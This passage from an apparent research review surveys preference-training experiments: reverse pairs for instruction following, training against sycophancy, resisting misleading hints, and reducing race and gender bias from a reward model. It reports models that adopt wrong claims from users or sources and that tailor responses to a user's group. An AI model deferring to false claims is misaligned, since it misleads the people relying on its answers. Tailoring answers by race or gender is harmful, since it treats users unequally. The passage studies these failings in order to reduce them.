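At the third turn, the shuffled control recovered half of the gap between forward-only training and the full method, even though its prompts did not fit the responses. Shuffled pairs cannot teach the model when a near miss is suitable, but they still penalise a preference for the corrections under every prompt. Part of the benefit may therefore come from weakening that preference rather than from learning when to reverse it. Wang and colleagues did not run the ranking test on the shuffled model, so nobody knows how much of the rise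 to 62.3% depends on matching each response to its own prompt.

Response length is another sign of a general shift. On IFBench, the average response grew from 1,584 tokens before training to 5,920 after forward-only training, but only to 2,565 after training with the reverse pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the forward-only model wrote more to cover more requirements. That habit could hurt performance in later turns even if the model understood the new instructions.

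The differences on single-turn tests are small and sometimes unstable. On IFEval, the full method scored 90.3 and forward-only training 87.4 in the main comparison, but they averaged 88.8 and 87.8 over three further runs. On IFBench, the full method did worse than a copy of the forward-only model saved after 60 training steps instead of 100, which scored 36.2. But that copy fell to 66.7 on the third turn of Multi-IF. Raising the number of reverse pairs from about two for every ten forward pairs, as in the main data, to three lowered the IFBench score to 32.8.

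Two other Qwen models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, also scored 1.4 to 4.1 points higher on IFBench with reverse pairs than with forward pairs alone. The published ranking results all come from the main 4-billion-parameter model. Larger models might be less likely to carry a preference over from one prompt to another because they distinguish prompts better, or more likely to because they learn general preferences faster.

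### From ranking responses to writing them

Like the DPO policy's rankings in the RMGAP tests, these rankings do not show which responses the model would write. Suppose that, under a synthesised prompt, the untrained model is 100 times as likely to write the near miss as the correction. If training reduces that ratio to 50, the ranking test records an error, although the model is still much more likely to write the near miss. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the main model's own responses to the synthesised prompts were correct.

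They do report this for function calling, in which a model writes an instruction for another program, such as a request for the weather in a named city. They repeated the whole procedure for this task, using calls with the right function but a wrong value. For example, a call for the weather in Lyon is wrong if the user asked about Paris but right if the user asked about Lyon. The training data had 342 forward pairs and 51 reverse pairs.

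| Measure | Forward pairs only | With reverse pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the two calls correctly under the synthesised prompt | 75.9% | 82.4% |
| Writes the right call for the synthesised prompt | 72.1% | 76.8% |
| Writes the right call for both prompts | 44.3% | 48.9% |

The third measure is close to an ideal test of prompt sensitivity, because a model that always made the same call would score zero. Adding the reverse pairs raised the score by 4.6 points, but the model still failed on at least one of the two prompts in about half of cases. Without a margin of error or a score for the untrained model, it is hard to say how much of this gain is due to chance, or whether forward-only training had lowered the score. On tau-bench, which tests longer tasks with tools, the untrained model completed 49.7% of tasks, the forward-only model 40.0% and the model trained with reverse pairs 47.9%.

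Forward-only training also worked far better for function calls, with 75.9% ranked correctly, compared with 6.8% of the earlier responses. Among held-out pairs of text responses from both teachers combined, the forward-only model was right under the synthesised prompt in 2.2% of the 91 pairs that differed in format or structure, but in 6 of the 10 that differed in content. One possible reason is that corrections of format errors share features, such as greater length, that a model can learn to prefer under any prompt. Wrong cities or dates share no such feature, since a value wrong in one pair may be right in the next. If so, the carry-over that Wang and colleagues found may be a greater danger for style and format than for edits like changing Friday to Monday.

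## Training experiments on which changes a model should respond to

Reverse pairs teach a model to rank two responses differently when the prompt changes. But a model should also keep its answer when the change gives it no good reason to revise it. For example, it should keep its answer of 56 if a user insists that 7 times 8 is 54, but correct a real error in its working if the user points one out.

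Current models differ greatly in how readily they change their answers when contradicted, and those that resist users more also tend to resist trustworthy sources more. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an added claim that contradicted the model's first answer, attributed either to the user or to a trustworthy source such as an expert or a textbook. In half the questions, the claim was right and the model's first answer was wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

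Instructions that warned models against deferring to users, without mentioning other sources, also made them less willing to follow a trustworthy source. For the four commercial models in the study, the two effects had a correlation of 0.87. The models did take some account of reliability, adopting a claim more often when the prompt gave its source a better record of accuracy. Preference training could increase or reduce this sensitivity to reliability.

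### Labels that ignore reliability

An experiment by Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, shows how training can blur the distinction between changes a model should respond to and changes it should ignore. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct puzzles with two possible answers and several clues, each with a stated reliability. After the model answered, a second message asserted the opposite answer. The model should have changed its answer if the message came from a reliable source. It should have kept its answer if the message only applied pressure, or if it came from a source that was right exactly half the time, because such a source is no more informative than a coin toss. The messages from the two sources were worded identically except for the description of their reliability.

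Training against sycophancy often uses some examples in which the preferred response keeps the answer under pressure, and others in which it changes the answer after testimony with reasons. The label then depends on the form of the message and not on whether the source is reliable. Yang and Yeung point out that swapping which sources are reliable, while keeping the prompts and labels the same, would not change the loss. Minimising the loss therefore does not train the model to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones.

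A trained model might keep a distinction between sources that it had already learned, so this argument does not prove that it will treat them all alike. To test this, the researchers varied the weight on the examples that favoured changing the answer. The table shows how often the model responded correctly in each situation, averaged over two training runs.

| Weight on changing the answer | Kept its answer under pressure | Changed it for a reliable source | Kept it against an uninformative source |
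|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 16% | 67% | 52% |
| 0 | 68% | 0% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 25% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 25% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 54% | 30% |
| 1 | 36% | 83% | 3% |
| 2 | 31% | 97% | 0% |

As the weight rose, the model followed the reliable source more often, but it also stopped rejecting the uninformative one. If a model treats the two sources alike, the last two columns should add up to about 100%, though the total can be lower because unreadable answers count as wrong. The total was between 84% and 108% for the trained models and 119% for the untrained model. The untrained model therefore distinguished the sources better than any of the trained ones, even though every trained model resisted pressure better.

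This supports the training claim more directly than most of the before-and-after comparisons, because the same model became less sensitive to a relevant detail of the prompt after preference training. But Yang and Yeung built the data to show this problem, so the result does not indicate how often ordinary preference data cause it.

An earlier experiment with trivia questions shows the benefit of including both outcomes for the same form of message. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models argue about the answers. They paired replies, marked as preferred the one that led to more correct answers later in the conversation, and trained models with DPO on three selections of these pairs. The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, averaged over three runs.

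| Training pairs | Kept a right answer when challenged | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Only cases for resisting | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Only cases for accepting | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Equal numbers of both | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training only on resistance nearly stopped the model from accepting corrections and did not improve resistance on average, partly because some runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. In the balanced data, the right response to a disagreeing message was sometimes to change the answer and sometimes to keep it, so the message's form could not predict which was right. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the balanced data mostly switched when it assigned a high probability to the proposed answer and a low one to its own. These two probabilities alone predicted its decision 96% of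 the time.

### Teaching a rule for when to change

Yang and Yeung then made the label depend on the source's reliability. The source now stated the probability r that it was right, and the clues determined the confidence p that the model should have had in its first answer. The correct rule was to change the answer only if r was greater than p.

Suppose the source says that it is right 75% of the time. If the clues give the first answer a probability of 70%, the odds in its favour are 2.33 to 1. The source's testimony against it divides those odds by 3, which lowers its probability to about 44%, so the model should switch. If the clues instead give the first answer a probability of 80%, the odds start at 4 to 1 and fall to 1.33 to 1, which leaves it with a probability of 57%, so the model should keep it. This calculation assumes that the source's errors are independent of errors in the clues.

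The example also shows why the model could not simply memorise which reliability figures require a change. A reliability of 75% requires different actions in different puzzles, so the model has to use both the clues and the source's statement.

After DPO training on a balanced set of such cases, the model made the right decision 84% of the time on average over three runs, up from 64% before. It also needed a more reliable source before it switched when the clues were stronger. When p rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the reliability at which the model switched half the time rose by 0.13 to 0.15, depending on the run, which is about half the 0.3 rise the rule requires.

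The researchers then varied the training to see what mattered. The table compares single variants, except the IPO figure, which is an average over three runs. IPO is another method that trains directly on preference pairs but uses a different loss.

| Training | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| None, but with instructions to weigh reliability | 72% |
| DPO, with both actions shown on the same puzzles | 85% |
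| DPO, with each action shown on different puzzles | 80% |
| IPO, with both actions shown on the same puzzles | 86% |
| Supervised training on the preferred answers | 50% |

As in the chart experiments, preference training taught the model to respond to a small change in the prompt. A model given supervised training on the same preferred answers did no better than guessing. Yang and Yeung conclude that preference optimisation is necessary. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they kept the rest of the training recipe fixed, and supervised training with settings chosen for it might have done better.

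The trained model's skill was also fairly narrow. It made the right decision 81% of the time when the prompt gave reliability as a percentage instead of a decimal, but only 43% of the time when the prompt used wording such as "correct on about 3 of 4 comparable cases". It was right 66% of the time with reliability figures that had not appeared in training, though many of these cases were harder because they were close to the threshold.

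A further test shows that learning to use one detail can make a model use another less. The researchers added an independent audit that contradicted the source's claim about its own reliability. The model followed the audit 25% of the time after training, down from 46% before. Such claims had always been accurate in training, so the model had not learned to discount them. A dishonest source could exploit this by overstating its reliability.

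### Keeping a right answer despite a misleading hint

Other training data teach a model to give the same answer to several versions of a prompt. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, MIST, and a training method, SCOPE. Each of MIST's 1,000 questions appears in four versions: with no hint, with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, with a hint pointing to the right answer, and with irrelevant extra text.

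One question asks which pack is the best value: 8 items for $14, 3 for $6 or 24 for $36. The right answer is the pack of 24, at $1.50 per item. In the misleading condition, a solutions document marks the pack of 3 as correct. In the correct-hint condition, it marks the pack of 24. In the irrelevant condition, it has no entry for this question. All of these edits preserve meaning.

The main measure counts questions that a model answers correctly without a hint but incorrectly with a misleading hint. The rate of these wrong flips was 10.5% for GPT-5.5, 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 35.0% for Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

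To build training data for SCOPE, the researchers looked for questions on which a misleading hint led the model to a wrong answer. The rejected response was that wrong answer with its full reasoning, and the preferred response was a correct one from the same model, usually written without any hint. The researchers used each question's pair under all four conditions, so 1,393 questions gave 5,572 pairs for training Qwen3-4B with ordinary DPO.

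The table compares SCOPE with simpler remedies. Supervised training used the same prompts and preferred responses as SCOPE. "Misleading cases only" used DPO without the other three conditions.

| Model and remedy | Wrong flips | Correct with no hint | Correct with a correct hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 35.0% | 94.5% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, warning in the prompt | 18.3% | 92.8% | 96.5% |
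| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | 17.4% | 93.4% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, DPO on misleading cases only | 19.1% | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, SCOPE | 16.3% | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, none | 31.5% | 69.5% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, warning in the prompt | 21.6% | 69.0% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, supervised training | 20.4% | 67.5% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO on misleading cases only | 23.3% | 70.9% | 56.4% |
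| Llama 3.2 3B, SCOPE | 20.6% | 72.0% | 80.0% |

SCOPE roughly halved the wrong flips for Qwen3-4B, but so did a simple warning in the prompt. SCOPE's advantage is mainly in the other columns, where it kept or improved accuracy while the other remedies usually lowered it. Training on misleading cases alone hurt Llama the most. Its accuracy with a correct hint fell from 78.5% to 56.4%, below the 70.9% it achieved with no hint. This suggests that the model had learned to avoid the hinted answer, since ignoring hints would have left its accuracy near 71%.

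After SCOPE training, correct hints still raised Llama's accuracy by 8 points, compared with 9 before training, and Qwen's by about 3 points, compared with nearly 4. The models were therefore still using hints, but they had not become better at using correct ones, so most of the improvement came from resisting incorrect hints.

The same response wins under all four prompts in these data, whereas crossed pairs reverse the preference. A model could therefore lower its loss in every condition by preferring that response regardless of the prompt. For the Friday riddle, SCOPE would label the horse answer as preferred whatever hint came with it, and this training would not penalise a model that also gave the horse answer to the Monday riddle. SCOPE therefore tests whether a right answer is stable, but not whether a model adapts when the question changes.

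The model may also have an easier way to distinguish preferred from rejected responses, which is to check whether they mention the hint. Rejected responses sometimes do, as when Qwen3-4B noted that a wrong total "aligns with the reference answer", while most preferred responses came from prompts without a hint. A model could therefore reduce the loss by learning not to cite outside hints to justify its answers. This would be useful against misleading hints, but the model would not have to judge which hints to trust.

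Sun and colleagues ran one test with altered questions, using 300 problems from GSM-Plus, a collection of modified school mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B solved 84.0% before SCOPE training and 87.3% after. With so few problems, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the test did not measure whether the model's wrong answers were correct for the original problems.

Supervised training prevented wrong flips nearly as well as SCOPE did, although it had failed completely in Yang and Yeung's experiment. The difference may come from the tasks. In SCOPE, the model can succeed by imitating the same correct solution under every condition. The reliability puzzles require it to change its answer when one number exceeds another, and it may not learn that rule by imitating correct final answers.

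### Prompts that differ only in race or gender

A model's cooking instructions should not depend on the user's race or gender. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as black or white, or as female or male. They labelled 1,737 pairs invariant, meaning that both versions should get the same advice, and 379 dependent, meaning that the difference should affect the answer, as in a request for notable female or male filmmakers. The other 466 pairs, such as requests for advice before a blind date, could reasonably be treated either way.

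The researchers first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on example conversations that did not mention people. They then used reinforcement learning on the invariant pairs, with scores from the newer Skywork reward model from the mismatch tests. This ordinary training made responses more helpful according to the reward model, but it also widened the differences between groups. The model's yes-or-no decisions on matters such as loans depended more on race and gender, and it answered fewer questions correctly when the right answer was to treat people equally.

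The reward model contributed to the problem. Demir and colleagues took responses with no words for race or gender and scored each one under both versions of its prompt. On average, the same response scored 0.243 higher under the white version than the black one, and 0.236 higher under the male version than the female one. A constant difference of this kind is harmless in GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method they used, because centring the scores under each prompt removes it.

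But the difference was not constant. Responses written for white users gained 0.331 when scored under the white version rather than the black one, while responses written for black users gained only 0.153. Half of this gap, about 0.09, is a bonus for scoring a response under the prompt it was written for. The bonus for gender was about 0.15. GRPO does not remove this bonus, which rewards the model for tailoring its responses to the group. The reward model is therefore too sensitive to the prompt here, whereas earlier tests found reward models that often missed changes that should have reversed a ranking.

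Ordinary GRPO cannot correct the problem because it never compares the responses to one version with those to the other. The researchers tried several ways of adding such a comparison. Their most successful method starts by sampling a group of responses to each version. It then rewrites the responses to the male version so that they refer to a woman, and scores them under the female version alongside the responses originally written for it. The training reduces the difference between the two average scores, and does the same under the male version:

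$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x, \tau(y'))]\Big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x', y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x', \tau(y))]\Big)^2$$

Here x and x′ are the two prompts, y and y′ are responses to them, and τ swaps words such as "he" and "she". Each difference involves only one prompt, so terms that depend only on the prompt cancel. They do not cancel in a simpler version that compares the average score under one prompt with the average under the other.

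Apart from the swapped words and the averaging, the two differences add up to IOPO's four-term comparison. IOPO makes this total large, whereas Demir and colleagues push both differences towards zero, because a response to one version should suit the other equally well. The same quantity can therefore be used to train a model either to respond to an edit or to ignore it, provided someone has decided which edits should matter.

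Training can reduce the difference by improving the weaker group's responses or by making the stronger group's responses worse. The method keeps the ordinary reward, which discourages making responses worse. On held-out prompts that mentioned no people, the method scored about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning.

Three judging models gave the method the highest score. They checked for changes in advice, assumed ability and tone, and for uninvited comments about race or gender. The judges were given one response at a time and had to predict how it would differ for another group, so they measured signs of bias more than actual differences. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only fair. None of the new methods fully prevented reinforcement learning from making decisions depend more on race and gender.

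Results from another method show that a narrow test can overstate how well training has worked. The method trained the model to assign similar probabilities to the next word under both versions of the prompt. The resulting model did well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests, but its longer responses still diverged. When asked about the role of a change management executive, it described an ordinary management job if the executive was male and a job centred on gender inclusion if the executive was female.

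The researchers ran separate training on a mix of invariant, dependent and other prompts to check that the model could still use race and gender when they mattered. They applied the new objective only to the invariant pairs. On dependent prompts, the judges' scores fell during ordinary reinforcement learning but stayed close to their starting level with the new method. The model used the relevant information to a similar extent after the new method and after ordinary training.

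On multiple-choice questions where the right answer treated groups differently, however, the model trained with the most successful method scored lower than the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. After this mixed training with the new method, race and gender also affected yes-or-no decisions as much as they did after ordinary training. The model had learned to be more selective in only some kinds of response.

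The labels also involve value judgments. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that people can disagree about when race or gender should affect an answer. Training a model to give similar responses cannot settle these disagreements, and it would do harm if applied to a pair where the difference matters.

### Pairing or coverage

Two experiments appear to disagree about whether the training data must show the same example under several prompts, but their controls changed different things. Yang and Yeung found that accuracy fell only from 85% to 80% when they removed this pairing. Sun and colleagues call matched pairs essential, because replacing them with "unmatched or random pairs" raised Qwen3-4B's wrong flips from 16.3% to 23.6%.

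| | Yang and Yeung | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Each puzzle appears with a source worth following and one worth rejecting | Each pair of responses appears under all four conditions |
| Control | The two situations appear on different puzzles | Unmatched or random pairs replace the matched ones |
| Directions of preference in the full method | Both changing and keeping the answer | Always the same correct response |
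| Directions of preference in the control | Both, in similar proportions | No reversed preferences described |
| Result of the control | Right decisions fall from 85% to 80% | Wrong flips rise from 16.3% to 23.6% |

In Yang and Yeung's control, every prompt kept a suitable pair of responses and the correct label. The training data still included cases where a reliable source should change the model's answer and cases where an uninformative source should not, but never both for the same puzzle.

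Sun and colleagues say little about how they made their unmatched pairs. If the responses came from other questions, the control removed both the repetition of one pair under four conditions and the connection between the responses and the prompt. The model could then have learned to reject off-topic responses, which would teach it little about misleading hints. The shuffled prompts in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* broke the same connection, and there too the result was better than with no reversals but worse than with suitable ones. Even with the unmatched pairs, Qwen3-4B made far fewer wrong flips than the untrained model's 35.0%.

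The DPO loss supports this reading, because no term in it depends on whether two records come from the same puzzle. Pairing can help only by changing which patterns in the data predict the preferred response. If both directions are present and nothing else distinguishes them, a model can learn the same rule from different puzzles. The experiments of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also suggest that covering both directions matters, because training on one direction worsened performance on the other. Yang and Yeung likewise saw Llama 3.1 drift towards never changing its answer when too many of the training cases favoured keeping it.

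Pairing may matter more for long responses than for Yang and Yeung's puzzles, where a response only had to report one of two answers. If most preferred responses are long for one kind of prompt and short for another, a model might learn which topics call for long responses instead of the intended rule. Crossed pairs rule this out within each pair of prompts, because each response is preferred once and rejected once. With unpaired examples, developers have to balance length, tone and every other feature across the dataset, including features they haven't thought of.

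The method of Demir and colleagues needs matched prompts for another reason. Its reward compares the responses to two versions of a request, so it cannot work without both. DPO's objective does not have this requirement.

Most plausibly, DPO needs correctly labelled examples in both directions, and showing the same example both ways is a reliable but not always necessary way to supply them. Yang and Yeung's result does not rule out a benefit from pairing, because their three main runs ranged from 81% to 88%, so the 5-point drop could be chance or a modest real loss. Researchers could test whether pairing helps in ordinary conversation by training one model on crossed pairs of long responses and another on the same number of uncrossed pairs with the same balance of preferences and suitable responses to every prompt.
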